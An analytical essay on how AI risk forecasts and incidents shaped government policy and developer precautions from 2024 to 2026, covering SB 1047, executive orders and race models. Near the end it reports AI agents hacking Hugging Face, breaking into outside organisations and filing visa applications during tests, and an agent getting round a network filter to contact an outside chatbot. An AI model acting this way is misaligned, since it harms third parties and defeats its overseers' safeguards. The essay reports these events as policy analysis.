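Several companies had argued against government restrictions on open models in their submissions to NTIA. GitHub wrote that "available evidence of the marginal risks of open release does not substantiate government restrictions". That was a fair summary in early 2024, provided the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions. Databricks said that the benefits of open models substantially outweighed the added risks, so developers should be free to release weights "even at the frontier level". This is harder to defend, because the frontier keeps moving and no study can measure the uplift from a model that nobody has built yet. In the passages NTIA quotes, neither company cites a particular uplift study.

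A similar argument arose over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety protocols, set out testing procedures and hire outside auditors. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren urged the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, to set it aside for further study. She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm from advanced models, and cited NTIA's advice against restricting open models.

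Lofgren was right that nobody had shown such harm and that tests for dangerous capabilities were immature. But tests too crude to support a law can't offer much reassurance either. The bill's testing and audit requirements might also have produced some of the evidence she found lacking.

Other opponents mostly made different arguments. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called the bill's benefits to California "essentially nil", partly because making bioweapons is already a crime. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* objected that developers can't shut down open models that others have downloaded. OpenAI endorsed Lofgren's concerns, but quoted her on the danger that companies would leave the state. An *Open Letter* to Governor Gavin Newsom appealed to evidence in general terms, saying that the bill was not "grounded in evidence". The uplift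 studies may have made the danger easier to dismiss as hypothetical, but there is little sign that they changed anyone's position.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote that such a law must be based on empirical evidence, but also that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He then asked a group of experts to advise on AI policy. Their final report, quoted in a California State Senate press release, found that evidence that AI adds to the weapons risk from novices had grown since their draft of March 2025. In September 2025, Newsom signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Officials may have been following the evidence both when the first bill was vetoed and when the second was signed. But the new law also required less of developers, which could equally explain why it was enacted.

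### Whether evidence should come before restriction

An analysis by the California State Assembly describes critics' argument that the evidence is too limited to justify regulation and that premature safeguards could stifle innovation. Hong and colleagues' trial gives this argument some support. The best models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, yet they gave novices little measurable help with the core laboratory tasks. A government that had restricted AI models because of their test scores might have given up a lot for little safety. Open models also let small companies build products and let academics study AI safety without a developer's permission.

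The Assembly's analysis also quotes the International AI Safety Report, which warns that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or even make it impossible to reduce the risk, if AI capabilities advance suddenly. The evidence is limited partly because few people have looked for it. Trials with human participants are expensive, and OpenAI kept its sample small partly to avoid teaching dangerous information to more people. Walsh points out that non-profit and academic researchers do not automatically get access to unreleased or modified models, even if they can fund a study.

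This dispute matters less for precautions that produce evidence. Requiring developers to test their models and publish the results is useful to both sides, because the results could show that stricter rules are unnecessary. A government could also test closed models, which run only on the developer's terms, to learn in advance what open models may be able to do. Casper estimates that open models trail closed ones by about six months. If a closed model gave novices serious help, officials would have roughly that long to decide what to do before people could download something similar.

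### When developers test their own products

A developer that tests its own model has a conflict of interest. It chooses the task, the number of participants and the score that counts as dangerous, and it decides what to publish. Without falsifying anything, a company could give too much reassurance by running a small study, finding no significant difference and stopping there.

The known studies do not show a bias toward reassuring results. OpenAI had outside experts score the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, and it published the footnote that helps its critics. Its result was also more worrying than RAND's, although RAND does not sell AI models. Hong and colleagues received money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, but they registered their main outcome in advance, and the analysts did not know who had used AI. Outsiders can't tell whether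 companies have left less reassuring studies unpublished.

Moral hazard adds to the problem, because a developer would bear only part of the loss from a catastrophe. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and its model could cause $1 trillion of damage. A $20 million test would lead to fixes that lower the chance of that damage by 1 in 10,000. This would reduce the expected damage by $100 million, so the test would be worthwhile for society. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss would fall by only $10 million, and it would save money by skipping the test.

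Outside evaluation makes the test more credible but doesn't change who bears the loss. Evaluators need pre-release access to the model without its safeguards, and enough independence to publish unwelcome results. They also have to keep up with the developers, and an eight-week laboratory trial is too slow for that. They could instead run quick written tests on every model and use occasional trials to check what the scores mean. If written tests usually overstate how much practical help a model gives, as Hong and colleagues' results suggest, a low score would be fairly reassuring and a high one would be a reason to run a trial. However, their single trial is not enough to establish that pattern.

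Liability gives developers a reason to care about harm to other people. It can also change what they say in public. According to the Harvard Gazette, the prospectus for Anthropic's planned sale of shares warns that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity". Companies that sell shares have a legal reason to disclose such risks, because investors can sue over misleading omissions. But Andreessen Horowitz argued that companies facing penalties for omitting a risk would list every danger their lawyers could think of, so readers would learn very little. Liability also can't make a company pay more than it has, so it doesn't solve the problem in the example.

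Insurance can cover larger losses than a company could pay alone, but it may increase moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers can more than offset this if they inspect their customers, charge riskier ones more and refuse to cover those that ignore safety standards. He doubts this will happen by default in AI. He suggests requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes through a specialised insurer, and barring them from relying on insurers they own. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has a stake in the idea, although he says the company did not fund his research.

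An insurer that believes an overly reassuring forecast could lose its own money, so it has a reason to check what the developer says. But some insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, and none has a history of insurance claims from AI catastrophes. They would have to set premiums largely by judgement, which is also how the superforecasters arrived at their 0.38% estimate.

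## Why governments moved from AI safety to AI opportunity in 2025

When the US government and several others turned from AI safety to AI's economic promise in 2025, officials said little about how dangerous AI models were, a question that people who argued over SB 1047 had at least discussed.

### From the repeal of Biden's order to the India summit

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The repeal was one of 78 in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which accused the previous administration in general terms of radical and unpopular practices.

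Three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump told officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to write a plan for keeping America's "global AI dominance". His reasons were economic competitiveness, national security, human flourishing and a wish for AI without ideological bias. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), called Biden's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome". "Unnecessarily" implies that the danger did not justify the requirements, but the fact sheet does not discuss the danger.

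At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, little more than a month after Biden signed the order, Trump promised to cancel it. The Washington Times (2024) quotes the promise, which he tied to a ban on using AI to censor Americans. By July 2024, Fortune (2024) reported, the pledge was in the Republican platform, on the grounds that Biden's order hindered innovation. The superforecasters' 0.38% forecast had been public since July 2023, early enough to have influenced the pledge, but nothing in the pledge or the platform suggests that it did.

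Vice President JD Vance set out the new approach at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that people at such conferences were often "too risk averse", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off and would unfairly help established companies. The Washington Times (2025) reported him saying that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Near the end, he said this did not mean dropping all concerns about safety, but he wanted governments to focus on the opportunity.

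Vance refused to sign the summit's final statement, according to Deseret News (2025). The statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, calls for AI to be "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure" and open to many participants. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports 64 signatories, including China. Britain did not sign either, but its government complained that the statement did too little about national security.

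Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute therefore kept its work on the most severe harms and retreated less than its new name suggests. In June the US government renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, but he still told the centre to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

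The administration published its AI Action Plan in July. The law firm Paul Hastings counts more than 90 policy actions in it, grouped under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. According to Time, the plan argued that companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" if America is to keep its lead, and threatened to limit AI funding for states with burdensome laws. The plan also warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks and recommended testing for them.

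In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws conflicted with national policy. His stated reason was the cost to companies of complying with many different laws.

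The names of the international summits changed too. Britain called the first one, in 2023, the AI Safety Summit. France called its summit the AI Action Summit, and India called its February 2026 summit in New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. India organised the programme around people, planet and progress, with safe and trusted AI as one of seven themes.

Officials did not cite a probability of catastrophe as a reason for any of these American or British decisions. Biden's order had not contained one either, so neither the earlier shift towards safety nor the later shift away from it seems to have depended on such an estimate.

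### China, growth, industry and the change of government

American officials mentioned competition with China more than any other reason. On the day Trump revoked Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones, and Trump described it as a wake-up call for the industry. The release may have strengthened the later steps, but it can't explain why he revoked the order, since he had promised to do so 13 months earlier.

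Competition with China can also make officials who take the danger seriously reluctant to pause AI development. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and lose control of the resulting systems. Vance had read it and said he worried about such things. When Douthat asked whether the government could order a pause if it had to, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on. A higher or lower risk estimate might not have changed his position much, since he had already read one of the most frightening forecasts and his objection to a pause was about China.

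The change of government explains the timing of the shift in Washington but not in London. Labour had been in power since July 2024 and had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. A week before Trump's inauguration, it published an AI Opportunities Action Plan that presented AI as a source of economic growth. By the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill containing the promised rules. Later American pressure may have made such a bill less attractive. In Paris, Vance warned that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Britain's choices are therefore not fully independent evidence of why governments changed course.

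Industry welcomed the new approach. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called Vance's speech a much-needed change, and the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a rejection of precautionary regulation. Investors and technology executives put more than $100 million into a campaign group that opposed strict AI laws. None of this proves that companies caused the change. Several large technology companies and investors had supported a ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99–1. Industry probably had more influence over details than over the general direction, which Trump had chosen as a candidate.

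### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the clearest statement that the danger was overstated. On 9 August 2025 he wrote on social media that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his argument. He said doomers had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, pull far ahead of its rivals and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the best models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising in different tasks.

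Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) also reports Sacks' caveat that the race was highly dynamic and "this could change". OpenAI had released GPT-5 two days earlier, and many users had found it a smaller advance than they expected. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote that month that the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence had effectively been proved wrong.

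Sacks had real evidence against one prediction, that a single company would pull far ahead. It was much weaker evidence about what would happen later. In *AI 2027*, for example, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, so nothing that happened by August 2025 could have refuted it. Suppose someone had thought there was a 20% chance of a rapid take-off by 2030, and only a 5% chance that such a take-off would have started by August 2025. Seeing no take-off by then should have lowered her estimate to

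(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 19%.

Close competition is also a danger that the 272 experts in the study on risk priorities took seriously. Sacks's evidence could reassure someone who feared a single dominant company, but not someone who feared that rivals would rush past safety tests.

His post came more than two weeks after the Action Plan, so it can't have caused the plan, the Paris speech or the repeal. He may have already held the same belief when he took office, and it could have influenced the plan, but a later post can't show that. The belief might have affected the December order against state laws, although the White House defended that order by citing compliance costs. Fortune (2025) reported that in November he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors. By January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he was warning that pessimism could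 make America lose the AI race. He was by then treating fear of AI as a danger in itself, regardless of what the latest models could do.

### A British committee that was reassured and still wanted safety tests

In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published a report on large language models. The committee considered a catastrophe, meaning more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions in financial damage, unlikely within three years, though it could not rule one out. It thought a threat to human existence was almost certain not to emerge within three years and highly likely not to within ten. It called fears about human extinction exaggerated and said that the government had focused too much on a narrow view of AI safety, at the risk of missing the technology's benefits.

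That is a reassuring forecast from legislators, who also explicitly asked to move attention from safety to opportunity. But while the committee wanted less attention on one danger, it wanted stronger precautions against others. It asked for mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models and called it naive to rely on voluntary commitments from a few companies. It also noted that nobody had agreed on the warning signs of a catastrophe, and wanted the government to deal with that immediately.

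A year later, ministers had followed only part of this advice. They had embraced the opportunities but had not made safety tests mandatory, and the renamed institute was concentrating on severe threats and had dropped bias, one of the more immediate problems. These choices are hard to reconcile with the idea that the committee's forecast led ministers to relax.

No official, legislator or think tank appears to have used the superforecasters' figures to argue for the changes in 2025. People who wanted to deregulate already had arguments about China and growth, and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would have been awkward to cite because many people find it worryingly high.

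### Newsom's warning about false security

One official worried that a safety law would cause complacency. In his September 2024 message vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. His argument relies on the theory of risk compensation, which holds that people take less care when they feel safer, but he offered no evidence that people would respond to the bill that way.

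The offset formula shows how much people would have to relax before the bill did more harm than good. If the large models account for 60% of the risk from AI and the bill would have halved that share, it would have cut the total risk by 30%. Carelessness would then have to raise the remaining risk by about 43% to cancel the benefit. If the large models account for only 10% of the risk, the bill would have cut the total by 5%, and an increase of 5.3% would cancel that. Newsom's argument therefore depends on most of the danger coming from models the bill did not cover. The models that alarmed officials two years later came from the largest developers, which is some evidence against that assumption.

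Newsom's warning is more plausible for legislators than for the public. Few Californians would have used AI differently because of a law on developers' safety protocols, but legislators who had passed one AI law might have considered the problem solved, much as British ministers trusted a pandemic plan designed for a different disease. Lawmakers could still address that risk by extending the rules to smaller models. Newsom's better reason for a veto was his concern that the bill would hold back useful work without considering where a system was used.

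### Mythos and the order on early access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes reports that officials then briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order, and that an early draft would have required government review of new models.

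In May Trump postponed signing a later version of the AI executive order because, he said, parts of it got "in the way" of America's lead over China, according to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. The final version allows up to 30, which Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) calls a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

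Trump signed the order on 2 June. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process works as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may offer the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
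4. The government and the developer together choose which partners get the model early, so that they can protect infrastructure such as hospitals and power grids.

Developers can decline, and the order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

In the order, Trump attributed these measures to "new national security considerations" and gave no estimate of the risk. In a more specific summary, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) pointed out that models can find unknown flaws by themselves, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with little human help. People had already observed these abilities, so no one had to forecast them.

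*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026, Scientific American) describes the order as a sharp change. It was a sharp change for an administration that had said it would not talk about AI safety, but the order compares less favorably with Biden's.

| Measure | What developers do | Required by law? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 to January 2025 | Report safety test results for the largest models | Yes |
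| Trump's order, June 2026 | Give the government early access to models with advanced cyber abilities | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Set up internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor | No |

Officials learn more from testing a model themselves than from reading a developer's report on it. But a company with something to hide could refuse to allow testing, whereas Biden's reporting requirement was legally binding.

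### The government's response to the break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and several other cases of AI agents entering outside systems came to light over the summer. In September Trump rejected Amodei's proposal to slow AI development. About two weeks later, on 29 September, he signed an accord at the White House with six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits. These promises are voluntary, although Trump called them "morally binding".

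On 4 October 2026, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, using the administration's new name for AI, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee the technology. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter proposes considering whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of breaches, hacking and attempts to get round safeguards. The report must also cover the consequences of excessive regulation. At its first meeting, the group asked the president's science advisers to study risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological dangers, and control of AI models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

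In an interview on 17 October, Clayton discussed a case in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that he used the case to explain why the group was considering a mandatory reporting law. He also said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible". So far this is only a statement, but it will reduce moral hazard if the government turns it into a legal duty to pay for the damage.

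Two Democrats in Congress doubted that the new group would achieve much. Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. In November the Justice Department announced its own task force. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will protect American AI from foreign governments, criminal groups and fraudsters. That mission doesn't obviously cover an agent that breaks into someone else's computer while its developer is testing it.

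### Did incidents move policy more than forecasts?

Events in 2026 suggest that the Trump administration responded more to demonstrated AI capabilities than to forecasts. It had opposed new safety rules for more than a year, but began writing some within weeks of seeing what Mythos could do. Officials then cited what models and agents had done to explain their plans. Forecasts had no comparable effect. For example, Trump turned down the slowdown that Amodei wanted despite the Anthropic researcher's 10% estimate.

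But other things changed in the same months. By October, Sacks was no longer the president's AI adviser, though he still takes part in Clayton's group as an outsider. A congressional election was approaching. National security officials also seem to have gained influence over AI policy, which may or may not be because of Mythos.

We also cannot fully separate incidents from forecasts. An official who hears that AI agents have broken into a company will probably raise her own estimate of the danger, even if she never puts a number on it. Earlier warnings may also have shaped how people responded to the new models. Anthropic restricted Mythos because its staff already worried about cyberattacks, and the restrictions helped make the model a government concern. If nobody had predicted that AI would become good at hacking, officials might have taken longer to see why a model that finds software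 flaws mattered to national security.

The response was also small, which limits what we can conclude from it. By early November 2026, after a year of alarming demonstrations and real break-ins, the federal government had one voluntary scheme for early access, one voluntary accord and a group studying whether to make companies report incidents. Trump's concern about China had shortened the early-access period before he signed the June order, and he kept repeating that rules must not stifle the industry. The incidents only partly overcame these concerns.

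A government that waits for incidents before acting will also be late for any harm that does not first occur on a small scale. When AI agents file stray visa applications, officials have time to prepare for agents that do something worse. But an AI-designed virus might not cause a small, containable outbreak before a large one, so officials would have to act on a forecast.

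## Why developers relax or tighten their own precautions

An AI developer has a reason to cut its safety tests if it comes to believe its next system is less dangerous than it feared, and another if a rival is about to release a better system. Several mathematical models of an AI race include both reasons, so we can use them to examine how much a change in estimated risk would matter.

### How much safety racing teams give up

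*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

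Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, so *se*/µ = 1/*n*, or

*s* = µ/(*en*).

If µ and the level of enmity, *e*, are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of a disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If there are only two teams and *e* is 0.5, neither team takes any risk.

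These teams know exactly how much danger they are creating. If a reassuring forecast instead led both teams to believe that the risk was only 80% of its true level, solving the equation again would give a safety level of 0.25. The true chance of a disaster would rise from 50% to 75%, while the teams would believe it was 60%. The effect is this large because the forecast makes cutting safety seem less dangerous and winning seem more valuable, since the winner's AI seems more likely to work. However, the model assumes that each team chooses its safety level only once and that the first AI decides everything.

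### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version it understands better. Both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

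Making the powerful version safer lowers the chance that each use ends in disaster, but it can also lead states to use it when they otherwise would not. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If the powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster per use, neither state ever uses it. Below about 17%, both use it whether they are ahead, behind or level.

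The first two rows of the table apply their numbers to risks of 21% and 16%. The third row extends the example to a reassuring forecast that is wrong.

| True risk per use of the powerful version | Risk the states believe | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 21% | 4% |
| 16% | 16% | 17% |
| 21% | 16% | 22% |

If an engineer reduced the technology's risk from 21% to 16%, states would take so much more risk in response that a disaster would become about four times as likely. This is risk compensation, as in Peltzman's model of driving, but here the extra risk-taking more than cancels the safety gain. A forecast that wrongly reported the same reduction would do even more harm, because states would take the same extra risks with a technology that is no safer.

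Further safety improvements below 17% reduce the total risk, because the states are already using the powerful version and can't become more reckless. For the same reason, safety improvements are more likely to help when enmity is high. The calculation also assumes that the states settle on the least dangerous stable behaviour, which real rivals may not manage.

### Why a small risk may not slow a race

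*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they advance their AI at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate, more slowly than AI can advance at full speed. The firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits for good, but only once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, which means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does.

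Here is an invented case. If both firms race, their profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster than if both pace themselves. A firm that slows down alone loses 20 points of growth, because its rival keeps advancing. Suppose that the yearly risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety knowledge, and that the firms start level with each other and with safety knowledge. Then Fudenberg and Koh's results imply the following:

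- If the risk is below 10% a year, the firms can't keep pacing themselves, because either would gain by racing.
- If it is between 10% and 20%, they may race or pace themselves, depending on how each expects the other to respond.
- If it is above 20%, they can pace themselves but won't both race for ever, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

In this model, a reassuring forecast changes what firms do if it moves the believed risk across one of these limits. A fall from 15% a year to 5% would end pacing, but a further fall to 0.5% would change nothing because the firms would already be racing. Even the AI experts' forecast of a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 is far below 10% a year when spread evenly over that period. But the limits are invented, and a disaster could end a firm's profits without killing everyone.

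Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits. Firms that also cared about the harm to others would find it easier to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know the risk and agree on it.

In the middle range, pacing depends on each firm noticing quickly when the other speeds up. If firms can keep new systems secret long enough, the agreement breaks down, so Fudenberg and Koh favour letting outside evaluators track what companies are building. Armstrong and colleagues had found that teams take more risk when they know one another's capabilities, but teams in their model choose only once, so they can't punish a rival for speeding up. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), another model by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm that stops can't restart. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does, and if they can't observe each other well, each holds out, hoping the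 other will stop first.

Gan tries to measure how much of the racing comes from competition. In his main scenario, three developers take 18 months to race through the most dangerous period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A binding limit on research for all three, chosen to serve their joint interests, would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 4.1%. Removing only the prize for finishing first would close more than 90% of the gap between the two probabilities. This share falls to 69% if the initial risk is 25%, and it also depends on the order in which he removes the causes of racing. The percentages are illustrations, because the inputs come from an imagined scenario. His model also suggests that a developer that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule for everyone, because its rivals slow down only partly.

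### An AI race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played as a technology company competing against one other player. In every round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

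Winners could lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table shows how often players chose unsafe development from the second round on. The last column gives each player's expected earnings if both always chose unsafe development. If both always chose safe development, each could expect 59 points.

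| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Expected points if both always choose unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 61 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 27 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 7 |

Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% had no detectable effect on how often players chose unsafe development, although they stood to lose far more if they were all reckless. Players in the 10% group chose it about 8 percentage points more often than the others. That difference was only just statistically significant, and no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for players' backgrounds and attitudes to risk. The researchers also added the 10% group later, and it included a much larger share of South Africans than the 60% group.

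The rival's previous move was a stronger predictor. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen safe development, those who were behind chose unsafe development more often, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. When a player had made an unsafe choice and the rival a safe one, the estimates suggested that being behind made unsafe development less likely. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had found nothing, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

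If AI developers behave like these players, a forecast will affect them less than their rivals' actions will. But a forecast could still have a large indirect effect if it persuades one developer to relax, because others may follow even if they don't believe the forecast. The comparison is limited because the players risked only a few pounds, and only winners could suffer a setback. An AI catastrophe would also harm the losers and people outside the race.

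### An argument against making AI safer

Safety work might backfire even if nobody became less careful. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not stop her from falling. It would be kinder to refuse, because a fall from four feet will only break a few bones. They argue that AI may be similar:

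1. At some point an AI system will fail badly, which they define as directly causing at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it happens.
4. We should not do things that we expect to make the outcome worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present, as a puzzle, an argument that we should not make AI safer. They ask anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is wrong.

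An optimist can reject the first premise by arguing that good enough safety measures would prevent the failure. But those measures might have to be very reliable. For example, if an early failure would certainly kill 10,000 people and a later one would kill a million, measures that delay the failure are worthwhile only if they also reduce the probability of the later one below 1%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become that reliable, because it depends on fallible people and a powerful system could do enormous damage during a brief lapse.

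Other critics reject the second premise because some measures limit the damage from a failure, like a net under the climber. Another objection is that the argument covers only the first failure. After an early disaster, developers would probably repair the system and continue. Withholding safety measures might therefore add an early disaster without preventing the later one, unless people learned enough from the first to avoid the second.

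The third premise is also false for some precautions. A pause keeps AI less powerful, and so does a test that leads a company to withhold a dangerous system. The premise is most plausible when a safety measure gives a system a clean record and its developer decides to build something more powerful because of that record.

### Growing used to danger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals in one of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000.

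Shuttles had flown 24 times before without such a loss, but that record did little to support the managers' estimate. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance that all 24 flights would be safe. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should still have given the engineers' figure a 44% chance of being right after those flights. By the time the shuttles retired in 2011, two of 135 flights had ended in disaster, or about 1 in 68.

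*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) points out that some people at NASA and its contractors already knew the seals were dangerous. The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained the failure to act as "normalization of deviance". Hot gas had damaged seals on earlier flights, but those shuttles had returned safely, and people gradually accepted the damage as normal. On this account, the managers' low risk estimate may have been as much a result of their confidence as a cause of it.

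Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published experiments on near misses in 2008. In one, participants judged a space mission's manager much more favourably when the mission had survived by luck than when it had failed, although the manager's decisions were the same. In another, people controlling a simulated Mars rover took more risk if they knew that earlier rovers had come through similar danger unharmed. The stated chance of damage was the same for everyone, so the near misses seem to have made the danger feel smaller. That fits the definition of complacency better than most of the behaviour in the race models, where firms take risks because they expect to gain from them.

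A good record can also mislead when conditions change. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing told regulators that a system on its 737 MAX 8 had already worked well on a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in important ways, which Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. AI test results can mislead in the same way once a more capable model comes out.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026

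In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Competition best explains the change, because that condition depends on Anthropic's position relative to its rivals and not on the size of the danger. A reassuring forecast probably doesn't explain it, because Anthropic has continued to warn of catastrophe, including in its share prospectus. Its reasoning resembles that of the hypothetical firm in Fudenberg and Koh, which loses more by slowing down alone than it would if both firms slowed.

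The pauses that summer followed incidents. OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks after discovering that its agents had hacked Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. It announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got round a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

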